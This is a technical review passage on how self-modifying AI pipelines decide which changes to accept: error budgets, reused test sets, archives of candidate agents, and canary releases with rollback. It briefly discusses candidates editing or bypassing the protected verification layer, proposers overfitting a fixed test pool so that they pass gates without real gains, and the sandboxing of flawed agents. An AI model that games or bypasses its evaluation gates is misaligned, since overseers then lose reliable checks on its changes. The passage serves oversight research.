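Comparing candidates with earlier versions is useful even without the statistics. If every candidate must score no more than 1 point below each version ever approved, the system can never fall more than 1 point below its best past version, apart from testing errors. This takes extra evaluations but no larger margin of proof. The comparison matters for self-modifying pipelines because a gate can let through a drop in performance that nobody chose to allow. For example, the ban on broken tasks in HarnessX can miss a large drop in the agent's chance of solving a task.

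### An error budget for the whole run

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, October 2025, heavily revised in 2026) applies a limit on total error to self-modifying systems. Its framework, SGM, replaces the formal proof in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with statistical evidence. A candidate must be strictly better than the incumbent, so SGM has no noninferiority margin. SGM limits the probability of any false commit during the run, and committing a candidate that changes nothing counts as a false commit.

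SGM separates screening from confirmation. In screening, the pipeline may try any number of candidates on development data and pick the one with the best score. The optimizer's curse inflates that score, so SGM doesn't use it for the decision. The gate freezes the chosen candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test before drawing fresh data to compare the two versions. Candidates that fail screening don't use any of the error budget.

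The budget δ is the probability of any false commit that the operator will tolerate, say 5%. Before the gate sees the results of the kth confirmation attempt, it reserves a share of δ for it:

α_k = δ / [k(k+1)]

With δ = 5%, the first attempt is allowed a 2.5% chance of wrongly succeeding, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the first K shares add up to δ[1 − 1/(K+1)]. This total stays below δ however large K becomes, so nobody has to know in advance how long the run will last. An attempt that fails or crashes still uses up its share, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

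The main theorem is that the probability of ever making a false commit is at most δ. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent passes attempt k with probability at most α_k, whatever happened earlier in the run. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, and the shares α_k sum to less than δ. This argument doesn't require the attempts to be independent, so the proposer may learn from earlier decisions. If the scoring rule and the mix of tasks stay the same throughout, the system never gets worse, with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem doesn't guarantee progress, since a gate that rejects everything also satisfies it.

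The proof also assumes that the gate works as described. Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, access to confirmation data, the test code and the budget record into a protected verification layer, which candidates may not edit or bypass. A change to this layer needs its own argument that the new rules are valid, because approval under the old rules does not authorize it. SGM is thus less free than Schmidhuber's machine, which may rewrite any part of itself.

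### How quickly the bar rises

The table below applies the shrinking shares to the exact paired test from the previous section, in which a candidate that wins w disagreements and loses none has a p-value of 1/2^w. The last two columns use the earlier case of 20 disagreements, where a truly better edit wins each with probability 70%.

| Decision | Permitted error | Straight wins needed | Wins needed out of 20 | Chance that the better edit passes |
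|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, at a flat 5% | 5% | 5 | 15 | 42% |
| 1st attempt, δ = 5% | 2.5% | 6 | 15 | 42% |
| 10th attempt | 0.045% | 12 | 18 | 4% |
| 100th attempt | 0.0005% | 18 | 20 | 0.08% |

On the first attempt, a gate with this much evidence accepts almost as many good edits as a flat 5% test would. By the tenth attempt it rejects 24 of 25 good edits, and by the hundredth it rejects practically all of them.

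The picture is better if the pipeline can add tests. Wu and colleagues give a formula for the number of paired observations that is enough to detect a true gain μ with probability 1 − β:

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 10 points, the formula requires about 2,000 observations at the first attempt, 3,300 at the tenth and 4,500 at the hundredth. These numbers are high because the formula is for a crude test, but their growth is still informative. Between the first and the hundredth attempt, the permitted error falls by a factor of 5,050, while the number of observations required rises only by a factor of 2.2. An error budget is therefore practical for a pipeline that can draw more test tasks as the run goes on, but very restrictive for one with a small fixed set.

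### The experiments with SGM

In the first experiment, the system was a numerical method for computing the area under a curve, and only the number of intervals it divided the curve into could change. Its true quality was the share of 36 problems it solved within a given tolerance, so Wu and colleagues could tell exactly which commits were false. They ran every gate 2,000 times at each of two tolerances, with 40 rounds per run.

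At the looser tolerance, a gate that used only screening, with eight sampled tasks per decision, made at least one false commit in 76.5% of runs, and all of those runs included a commit that made the system worse. With SGM, none of the 2,000 runs had a false commit, which puts the true rate below about 0.2%. SGM's final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for screening alone, but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. At the stricter tolerance, screening alone made no false commits and reached the same final result as SGM.

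Another gate in the experiment confirmed candidates on fresh data but tested each one at a flat 5%. It also made no false commits at the looser tolerance and reached the same 77.7% with slightly fewer evaluations than SGM. The experiment therefore supports confirmation on fresh data but gives no evidence that the budget adds any benefit.

A second set of simulations did separate the two, using a mix of helpful, useless and harmful candidate changes, again with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds in each of four settings. Between 3.4% and 4.0% of runs had a false commit under the flat test, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under the budget. Nearly all the errors the budget prevented were commits that had no effect. Even under the flat test, at most one run in 2,000 contained a harmful commit.

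The budget provided this protection but produced lower final utility than the flat test in all four settings. When the largest available gains were 0.25 on the simulation's scale, the budget let through 5.0 helpful changes per run instead of 5.4, and final utility was 1.25 instead of 1.30. When the largest gains were 0.10, it let through 0.3 helpful changes instead of 1.3, and final utility was 0.03 instead of 0.12.

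A separate calculation explains the drop. With at most 512 observations, a candidate with a true gain of 0.10 had a 28.7% chance of passing confirmation at a flat 5% error level, but only a 4.6% chance at the tenth attempt under the budget. Both chances are low partly because Wu and colleagues used a betting test whose fixed stake suits larger gains. The best possible test on the same data would have a 73% chance of passing the candidate at the flat level, but only a 14.6% chance at the tenth attempt. A better test would therefore have helped, but could not have made up for the smaller share of the budget.

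The last experiment trained a real image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. In each of two rounds, the proposer continued training the current model at three different learning rates, and the candidate that did best on development data was tested for confirmation on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The first candidate won 3,941 disagreements with its parent and lost 954, a gain of 11.9 points, and the gate accepted it. The second was 0.4 points ahead on the development data, but it won 401 disagreements and lost 405 in confirmation, and the gate rejected it. A final check on 12,804 other images supported the first decision and showed the second candidate only 0.04 points ahead of its parent. A flat 5% test would have made the same two decisions.

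In the revised version, Wu and colleagues also withdraw claims about earlier runs. They no longer count their results on CIFAR-10 (a set of small images) or a simulated moon landing as certified improvements, because the lower bounds on the gains were below zero. They now call a 40-round run on ImageNet-100 exploratory. The evidence that SGM works on a real learning system therefore consists of one run with two decisions.

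### When every round uses the same tasks

SGM's theorem requires fresh data for each confirmation, but most pipelines reuse one fixed test set, which weakens any statistical guarantee. If someone chooses 100 versions in advance and scores them all on the same 1,000 tasks, the chance that any score is off by more than 7 points is about 1%. Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that this calculation no longer holds once the choice of the next version depends on earlier scores.

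In an extreme example, someone submits 99 lists of random answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, reverses every list that scores below half, and lets the 99 lists vote on each question. The resulting list scores about 60% on these questions, but it would score 50% on any others. Each reported score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and the vote combines this information. A proposer doesn't do this on purpose, but it can receive the same kind of information. In SkillOpt, for instance, it sees how far each rejected edit lowered the score on the selection tasks.

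Blum and Hardt designed an algorithm, the Ladder, to keep machine-learning competition leaderboards accurate when contestants submit repeatedly. The Ladder stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, and the contestant learns only that the submission didn't beat it by more than the step.

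This works because contestants can learn little from the answers they get. With a step of 5 points, the best score can rise only about 20 times between 0 and 100%, however many submissions there are. There are therefore relatively few possible sequences of answers, and relatively few submissions that a contestant could base on them. When the possible submissions are few enough, the ordinary calculation for versions fixed in advance applies again. The worst-case error of the Ladder grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, while on an ordinary leaderboard it grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

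The worst-case guarantee requires a very large step. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives it as the cube root of ln(kn)/n for k submissions and n tasks. For 100 submissions and 1,000 tasks that is 23 points, which would reject nearly every real improvement. Blum and Hardt also offer a version without a preset step, which reports a score only if the improvement is statistically significant. A gate like SAGE would come close to this if it hid the scores of rejected candidates from the proposer. The danger may also be smaller in practice than in theory. Blum and Hardt tested their algorithm on the submissions to a real Kaggle competition and found that little overfitting had occurred and that the differences from the original leaderboard were not statistically significant.

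Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, use a different filter. The analyst sees a training set in full but can query the holdout set only through an algorithm that scores each candidate on both. If the scores differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, the algorithm returns the training score, which tells the analyst almost nothing new about the holdout set. If they differ by more, the candidate has overfitted, and the algorithm returns the holdout score with random noise added. Each holdout score returned uses up part of a fixed allowance, and when the allowance runs out, the analyst needs a new holdout set. In a self-modifying pipeline, the training set would be the tasks whose failures the proposer studies.

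In the ImageNet-100 run, Wu and colleagues instead drew a new random sample for each decision from a fixed pool of about 50,000 images. The test remains valid even if some images are drawn again, but only for accuracy on that pool. A proposer that gradually learns the pool's peculiarities can keep passing the test without improving on other images.

### Edits that change the data on which they are judged

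A commit can also change the data an agent receives. If a customer-service agent starts to ask more questions, its customers write different messages, and past conversations become a poor guide to how well the new version will do. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adds a correction for this to an SGM-style gate for changes to an agent's harness.

The gate runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks with matching random seeds and computes a lower bound on the average gain that remains valid however often the gate checks the results. It then measures the distance between the two versions' score distributions, multiplies it by a sensitivity ε, and subtracts the product from the lower bound to get a corrected gain. For example, if the lower bound is 3 points, the distance is 8 points and ε is 0.25, the corrected gain is 1 point. The gate accepts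 the candidate if the corrected gain is no lower than minus a set tolerance, and stores a certificate that records the decision and the share of the error budget it used.

The correction is only as good as the operator's assumed value of ε. Sengupta knows of no way to estimate ε during the run that comes with its own guarantee. Any tolerance above zero is also a noninferiority margin against the latest version, so bio-creep can return even if the gate stays within its error budget.

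Sengupta's schedule for dividing the budget differs from SGM's but also works for a run of unknown length. At δ = 5%, it happens to require the same 6, 12 and 18 straight wins at the first, tenth and hundredth attempts. The exact schedule seems to matter less than having a budget at all.

The experiments provide little evidence of how well the gate works. The gate took about 90 minutes per round, compared with 7 for all the other components combined, so Sengupta left it out of the main comparison. In the one run that used it, on 52 real software bugs, it accepted no edits. That run solved 36 bugs, and a control run with the same configuration solved 29. The gap of 7 bugs can only be noise, yet it is larger than the gain of 5 that Sengupta attributes to the full system with the same model. Sengupta also states that nobody has proved the gate safe when the proposer adapts to it and each commit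 changes the data.

### Whether a limit on the whole run is too cautious

ZayxShawn considered correcting for the number of decisions but decided against it, partly because a fixed correction requires the number of tests in advance. The schedules of Wu and colleagues and of Sengupta don't need this number.

The other reason came from an experiment. ZayxShawn tried a rule that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of commits that are false, and weights recent decisions more than old ones. In the runs with a planted flaw whose repair was worth 57 points, this rule missed the improvement entirely when its error level was 1%. With 20 test tasks instead of 40, it gained 41 points on average. PACE found the full improvement in both cases.

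This is evidence against that rule more than against error budgets. Removing a flaw worth 57 points wins about 23 of 40 tasks. If the candidate loses almost no others, it would pass SGM's exact test even at the hundredth attempt, where 18 straight wins are enough. ZayxShawn did not test a budget of this kind.

For small gains, however, Wu and colleagues' results support the criticism that the budget is too cautious. When the largest gains in their simulations were 0.10, the budget blocked three quarters of the helpful changes, and almost all the errors it prevented were harmless. They also prove that a gate with such a budget accepts only finitely many changes, even if good candidates keep coming, when each attempt has a fixed maximum number of win-or-loss observations. Their bound on the number of accepted changes is far too large to be useful for predicting when a real pipeline would stop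 accepting them.

The budget adds more protection in longer runs. In the simulations, about 4% of 40-round runs had a false commit under the flat 5% test. This is far below the 64% calculated earlier for twenty worthless candidates, because the screening removed many bad candidates and the betting test is stricter than its nominal level. If errors continued at that rate, about a third of 400-round runs would contain one. Over a few dozen rounds, fresh confirmation data provides most of the protection, and a budget mainly blocks improvements. Over hundreds of rounds, a flat test can't be relied on to prevent every false commit, and the operator has to choose between a budget that makes later improvements ever harder to accept and a renewable allowance like that of Feng and colleagues, which tolerates an occasional bad commit.

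## The case for keeping changes that score worse

Statistical tests and error budgets both help a gate refuse candidates that bring no improvement. People who build archives of candidates object that some of these are worth keeping. If every change must raise the score, a pipeline can reach only versions that a series of improvements leads to, and the best version may be reachable only through several worse ones. This objection applies equally to a gate that measures every candidate without noise.

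### A landscape with a dip

Suppose a pipeline has six possible versions, and each edit moves it to a neighbouring one. The true scores in this invented case are:

| Version | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 60 | 66 | 70 | 66 | 68 | 80 |

Version C might be a coding agent whose instructions are all written for a tool that overwrites whole files. Version D replaces that tool with a line editor, which the instructions don't fit. Version E fixes some of the mismatch, and version F has instructions written for the line editor.

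The greedy rule moves from A to B to C and stops there, at a local optimum, because both neighbours of C score 66. More testing would only confirm that D is worse. A rule that tolerates a loss of up to 4 points can move down to D and then on to E and F. It then stays at F, because going back to E would lower the score by 12 points. If the proposer suggests either neighbour with equal probability, getting from C to F takes 18 proposals on average, because the pipeline often moves back towards B first.

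Meanwhile, the pipeline runs on versions that score 66 or 68. The rule also provides no way to tell whether F exists. If the score drops 4 points at every step, the rule can let it fall all the way down, which is the bio-creep described in the previous section.

Even a real improvement can prevent later ones. Cai and colleagues construct a mathematical example in which a successful first update leaves the proposer with no chance of generating another change that meets the standard.

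A greedy pipeline sometimes gets past a dip by accident, when noise gives a worse version like D a high enough score to be accepted. A gate that requires statistical evidence of improvement accepts such versions far less often, so it also makes these accidental escapes rarer.

### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing, an optimisation method from the early 1980s, turns tolerance into a probability and lowers it over time. It always accepts a better version, and it accepts a worse one with probability

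exp(−loss/T)

where T is a "temperature" that the operator sets. At T = 4, the step from C to D loses 4 points and passes with probability e⁻¹, or 37%. The step from F back to E loses 12 points and passes only 5% of the time. At T = 1, the chance of leaving C for D is down to 2%, and the rule is close to greedy.

The operator starts with a high temperature T so the search can cross dips in score, then lowers T so the search settles. If T stayed at 4 for a very long run, the time spent in each version would be proportional to exp(score/T), so the pipeline in the example would spend about 12 times as many rounds at F as at C. If T falls too quickly, the search gets stuck at C.

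Annealing suits problems where a computer can try thousands or millions of versions quickly. A self-modifying pipeline may try only 80, each taking hours to test. Annealing also keeps only the current version, so a pipeline that replaces C with a lower-scoring version can't simply return to C if the change doesn't lead to an improvement.

### Archives of different solutions

An archive solves the problem of returning by keeping the old versions. The question is then which ones to keep.

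Lehman and Stanley's novelty search ignores the score and rewards a candidate for how far its behaviour is, on average, from the most similar behaviours seen so far. Their standard illustration is a robot in a maze. If the robot is rewarded for getting close to the exit, it drives into a dead end near the exit and stays there. If it is rewarded for ending up somewhere new, it keeps exploring after it has tried the dead ends and eventually reaches the exit. The method is weaker where there are endless ways to be different and useless, which is surely true of an agent's code.

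Quality-diversity methods reintroduce the score, but only to compare similar solutions. In Mouret and Clune's version, the archive is a grid of behaviour types, and each cell holds the best solution of its type. Coding agents could be sorted into cells by cost per task. A cheap agent that scores 45% would compete only with other cheap agents, and an expensive one that scores 70% could not replace it. The greedy rule still applies within each cell, but a new type of solution has time to improve before it has to beat the established ones.

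### How the Darwin Gödel Machine uses its archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine has no such cells. It keeps nearly everything and relies on the choice of parents to direct the search. One iteration on SWE-bench, the set of real software bugs, goes like this:

1. The system draws a parent from the archive at random, with unequal chances.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one feature to add, and writes it into its own code to produce a new agent.
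3. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it compiles and can still edit code, it enters the archive, however low its score.
4. Agents that pass this check attempt 50 more tasks. Those that solve over 40% and rank among the archive's top two go on to a total of 200.

The draw favours agents with high scores and few working children, but every agent keeps a nonzero chance of being picked. In a simplified version, each agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has nine children gets a weight of 5, while one that scores 30% and has one child gets 15, so the weaker agent is three times as likely to be picked next.

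Besides the rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. The improvements also carried over to another model and another benchmark. The best SWE-bench agent had evolved using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the base agent. It scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never attempted.

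Two of this agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A greedy gate would have rejected both. This is consistent with the argument for keeping changes that score worse, but it doesn't prove that the drops were real or necessary. A score near 40% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, so an apparent drop can be due to chance. A pipeline that rejected those two versions might also have found another way to improve.

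Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with one component removed at a time. When the base agent, rather than the improved agents, made every modification, the early gains soon tapered off. When they removed the archive, each modification built on the newest version that could still edit code, and one poor change made later progress harder. The full system beat both variants on both benchmarks.

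However, neither variant used a greedy gate. The run without an archive accepted every working version, however badly it scored, and could not return to an earlier one. Its failure is a reason not to accept every working version while keeping only the latest. A greedy gate would also have rejected the poor changes that held this run back, but the experiment did not test whether it would have performed as well as the run with an archive.

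### Hyperagents, a repeat with more runs

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each parent derives its next modification from its logs by following a fixed procedure written by humans. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this procedure part of the code that the agent can rewrite. They ran each variant five times, for 100 iterations per run, on two jobs at once. The jobs were predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and writing reward functions, the scoring formulas used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median score on held-out test tasks, with the 95% interval in brackets.

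| Variant | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Fixed modification procedure | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |

The differences between the full system and the two reduced variants are large and statistically significant. But here too, each new version in the runs without an archive automatically replaced the previous one, so the comparison is with accepting every change, not with a greedy gate. The zeros also exaggerate the difference in reviewing ability, because the starting agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. A median of zero over five runs means that at least three runs without an archive never produced an agent that fixed this and scored above zero in testing.

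The robot task contains a clear local optimum. In training, agents wrote rewards that taught the robot to walk. The test asked for a reward that would get its torso as high as possible. A robot can do fairly well by standing tall, but it does better by jumping, and small changes to a standing posture don't lead to a jump. Agents from the full system almost always wrote rewards that produced jumping. Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the team had adapted to these tasks by hand often remained at standing tall, although that system has an archive too. An archive makes it possible to leave a local optimum, but something still has to propose the right change. (The two systems' scores, 0.372 and 0.348, were not significantly different.)

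### A direct test against greedy choice

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the greedy rule itself. It describes a system that improves prompts, keeps a pool of candidates, and records which ones do best on each validation task. A candidate that is best on at least one task can become a parent, unless another candidate is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The system more often picks candidates that lead on more tasks.

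Suppose there are seven tasks. Candidate X solves the first six, while candidate Y solves the first three and the seventh. A greedy rule would keep only X, because it solves more tasks. GEPA also keeps Y, because no other candidate solves the seventh task. It picks the parent of each new version in proportion to the number of tasks on which each candidate is among the best. That number is six for X and four for Y, so GEPA picks Y 40% of the time, and later versions can build on whatever Y does right on the seventh task.

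Agrawal and colleagues then changed only the rule for choosing parents. One alternative always edited the candidate with the highest average score. Another, beam search, kept the top four candidates. They tested the original rule and both alternatives on four benchmarks, using the small model Qwen3 8B.

| Choice of parent | HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | IFBench (following instructions) | HoVer (checking claims) | PUPA (protecting private data) | Average |
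|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| Always the best | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 |
| Top four | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Best on some task | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |

The per-task rule gained 12.4 points on average, about twice as much as always picking the prompt with the highest average score. In the search that Agrawal and colleagues show in detail, always picking the top prompt led to one improvement, and the rest of the budget went to refining it without success. On IFBench, the final prompt from this method scored lower than the starting prompt. Keeping the top four prompts instead of one didn't help, presumably because the prompts with the highest averages are often similar. Agrawal and colleagues give no error ranges for the comparison, but the per-task rule came first on all four benchmarks.

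GEPA is nevertheless stricter than the Darwin Gödel Machine. A new prompt enters the pool only if it outscores its parent on a small batch of training tasks. In the six-version landscape, this check would usually reject D, just as a greedy gate would. GEPA's results therefore support building on versions that score below the best one overall, but not accepting edits that score below their parent.

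A pool also lets the system combine the strengths of two lineages. GEPA can merge two candidates by taking one component's prompt from the first and another component's prompt from the second. Across six benchmarks, merging raised the average gain from 12.2 to 13.3 points with GPT-4.1 Mini, but lowered it from 9.6 to 7.2 with Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues blame the drop on timing, since merging is most useful after the lineages have diverged.

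### Whether a good score predicts good descendants

Score-based parent selection assumes that agents which do well on the benchmark are also good starting points for further improvement. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by correlating each agent's score with the highest score that any of its descendants reached in a finished search tree. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's searches, the correlation was 0.29 on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, a self-improving coding agent that always modifies the best version so far, it was 0.44 and 0.27. An agent's own score is therefore a weak guide to how well its descendants will do.

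Part of this weakness comes from the comparison itself. Scores from a few dozen tasks are noisy, which lowers any correlation. Early agents also have more descendants, so it is more likely that one of them does very well. The base agent is the extreme case, because it has a low score but every later success descends from it.

Wang and colleagues propose to judge an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. In theory, the measure is the expected quality of the best agent that the clade will eventually produce. They prove that a system which knew this value exactly could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, if proofs cost nothing, tests are repeatable and only the final agent matters. In practice, they estimate it by pooling all the test results in the clade:

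clade score = tasks passed by the agent and its descendants / tasks attempted by them

Suppose agent P passes 24 of 60 tasks and its three descendants pass 33, 36 and 39. P's clade score is 132/240, or 55%. Agent Q passes 30 of 60, but its two descendants pass only 24 and 21, for a clade score of 42%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine ranks P above Q as a parent because P has the higher clade score, even though Q has the higher individual score.

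To test the clade score without circularity, Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant. The score still correlated with that descendant's result at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

The system draws a random value for each agent from a distribution around its clade score, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider when the clade has had few tests, so an agent from a little-tested lineage can still be chosen even when its score isn't the highest. As the budget runs out, the distributions narrow and the system more often picks the agent with the highest clade score.

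It also tests agents one task at a time, so an agent that keeps failing stops using up the budget. It adds a new agent only when the number of evaluations, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. That allows about 16 agents after 100 evaluations and 55 after 800.

The table shows the best agent that each system found with at most 800 evaluations.

| System | SWE-bench subset | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
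|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | broke down after 360 evaluations | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

SICA, the closest of the three to a greedy rule, came last on both benchmarks, but the differences are small. On 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine led the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks and SICA by four, and the results have no error ranges. The saving in computing time is more convincing, although much of it probably comes from testing one task at a time and running many jobs in parallel.

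In a larger run with 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the system raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested that agent on 207 tasks that the search had not used, from a related benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. It solved 40.1% of them, 11 more tasks than its ancestor, which solved 34.8%. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, solved 39.6% with the same model.

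### The gate that AlphaZero dropped

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned only by playing against itself. After each stretch of training, the new network played a match against the best network so far and had to win more than 55% of the games to replace it. The margin guarded against luck. In a 400-game match, an equally strong network would pass only about 2% of the time, but a slightly better one, which would win 52% of games in the long run, would pass only 11% of the time.

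*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, which had no such gate. It kept one network, updated it continually and always used the latest version to generate new games. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go, so a program could reach the highest level without a gate between successive versions.

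The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because other things changed as well. For example, AlphaGo Zero used the symmetries of the Go board, and AlphaZero did not. The old gate also only decided which network generated the training games. Training continued from the newest network even after it lost a match, so removing this gate was a smaller step than removing one that discards rejected changes. In self-play, the rules of Go also determine who won, an advantage that few pipelines share.

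### The cost of a full archive

Critics of permissive acceptance can point out that an archive also fills up with harmful versions and versions that scored well by luck, and that testing them all takes a lot of time and compute. A single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks. GEPA used most of its budget to score candidates on the validation set, not to learn from failures.

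Luck is a particular problem at the end of a run, when someone has to pick the best agent from a large archive. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The base agent scored 14% on both, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. The search had found an agent that suited those 50 tasks, which weren't easier in general.

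The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a similar problem early in each agent's testing. Easy tasks finish sooner, so the first scores were too high. Many agents passed their first ten tasks and then scored lower. It took more than 50 tests for the bias to almost disappear.

A harmful version can also do damage even if it never gets the top score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a parent agent creates a new agent by editing its own code, so a flawed agent in the archive may pass on its flaws. A flawed agent also runs programs whenever the system tests it or picks it as a parent. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, and recorded every agent's ancestry.

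### Separate thresholds for exploring and deploying

Supporters of archives reply that a version can be good enough to build on without being good enough to use. A pipeline can set a loose threshold for entering the archive and a strict one for replacing the deployed version. In the six-version landscape, C would keep serving users while the search went through D and E. Only F would become a candidate for deployment, and users would never get a version that scored below 70.

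The four systems with archives already use different rules for the two decisions:

| System | What the search may build on | What it returns at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Any agent that compiles and can edit code | The agent with the best benchmark score |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Any agent in the tree | The agent with the best cautious estimate of its score |
| Hyperagents | Agents in the archive, with better scores favoured | The agent with the best validation score, or training score if there is no validation set |
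| GEPA | Prompts that beat their parent on a small batch and lead on some task | The prompt with the best validation average |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's final rule is the most careful of these. It uses each agent's test results to estimate how low its true success rate could plausibly be, then returns the agent with the highest estimate. If the first percentile is used as the estimate, an agent that passed 5 of 5 tasks gets 46%, while one that passed 45 of 60 gets about 60%.

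None of the four final rules is a strict gate, though, because each picks the top-ranked candidate without testing whether it really beats the version in use. Zhang and colleagues also didn't deploy the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine discovered. These experiments provide some evidence for loose exploration, but they don't compare one threshold with two under the same testing budget.

The statistical argument for two thresholds is stronger. Suppose a run has 80 candidates and the 5% error budget of Wu and colleagues' SGM. If every candidate needs a confirmation test, the eightieth test is allowed only a 0.0008% chance of wrongly passing its candidate, so the candidate needs 17 straight wins. If the pipeline explores freely and nominates one version for deployment every 20 rounds, it runs only four tests. The last is allowed a 0.25% chance of error, so the nominated version needs 9 straight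 wins. SGM's rules allow this because screening uses none of the error budget. Each nominated version also combines several rounds of progress, and large gains are easier to confirm than small ones.

Nominating less often makes users wait longer for each improvement. A version that differs from the incumbent by many edits is also more likely to break something that used to work. A rule against versions that break tasks may then block it, and it is harder to tell which edit caused the failure. The deployment test needs tasks that the search has not used, or it will reward the same lucky fit that inflated the Polyglot score.

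An older method, the success-story algorithm, judges changes over time instead of using a second test. Schmidhuber and colleagues developed it in the 1990s, and Wang and colleagues cite it as a forerunner. It lets a system modify itself without proving anything in advance. At certain checkpoints, the system reviews the reward it has earned since each change and undoes the changes that were not followed by a higher long-term rate of reward.

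## The case for light gates, production monitoring and rollback

The success-story algorithm evaluates a change by what follows it. Many engineers who run systems with real users want to do the same, because they doubt that any offline test covers real use. Test authors can't foresee everything users will ask, and a test environment lacks users' files, history and live traffic. These engineers would therefore use a light gate, release each change that passes to a few users first, watch the results, and reverse the change if it does harm.

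Suppose an agent handles 2,000 conversations a day and fails in 10% of them, and a commit raises the failure rate to 13%. If everyone gets the new version and nobody notices for 30 days, the commit causes 1,800 extra failures. If only 5% of users get it and the operator rolls it back after eight days, it causes 24. A gate would have to stop 74 of every 75 such commits to reduce expected failures as much by testing alone.

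### From shadow run to rollback

A staged release often begins with a shadow run. The candidate receives copies of real requests, but users see only the incumbent's answers, so the candidate's mistakes don't reach them. Every request must be run twice, and the operator must block any real action by the candidate, such as sending an email, or it would happen twice. Conversations are also hard to shadow beyond the first reply, because the user's next message responds to the incumbent's answer.

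In a canary release, a small share of users get the candidate's answers. The operator should assign whole users at random, so that nobody switches between versions mid-task, and compare them with the incumbent's users over the same days. In the example above, a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 13% still lets one in five such commits through. The test needs about 800 canary conversations with a 5% canary, which takes eight days, or about 930 with a 20% canary, which takes little more than two days. The number of extra failures is similar either way, so a larger canary mainly saves time, while a smaller one limits the damage if the candidate is far worse than expected.

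After the canary, the operator releases the candidate to nearly everyone but keeps a control group on the old version for some weeks. If failures rise in both groups, the commit is probably not the cause. In a self-modifying pipeline, the control group can stay on one version through many commits. If each of twenty commits adds half a percentage point to the failure rate, a canary is unlikely to detect any one increase, but the two groups end up 10 points apart. However, the control group misses real improvements in the meantime.

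Rollback restores an earlier version, which requires a stored copy of that version and data it can still read. Reversing the latest commit is fairly simple, but reversing one from ten commits ago is harder because later edits may depend on it, and the operator may have to undo all ten.

### MOSS: user approval and a health check

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that rewrites the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat services such as Slack and Discord. The pipeline starts from user complaints, produces a new version, and can roll it back automatically.

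1. **Collect.** MOSS scans recent conversations for passages where the assistant did badly, and users can flag others. By default, eight passages make a full batch.
2. **Repair.** An external coding agent diagnoses the failures, plans a fix and writes it. A review follows both the plan and the code.
3. **Replay.** MOSS builds the candidate and runs the tasks from the batch in isolated copies, several times each. A model rates four to seven points per task on a four-level scale. If the ratings stop improving over several attempts, MOSS settles for the best result so far.
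4. **Ask.** The assistant tells the user that a new version is ready. Nothing changes until the user agrees.
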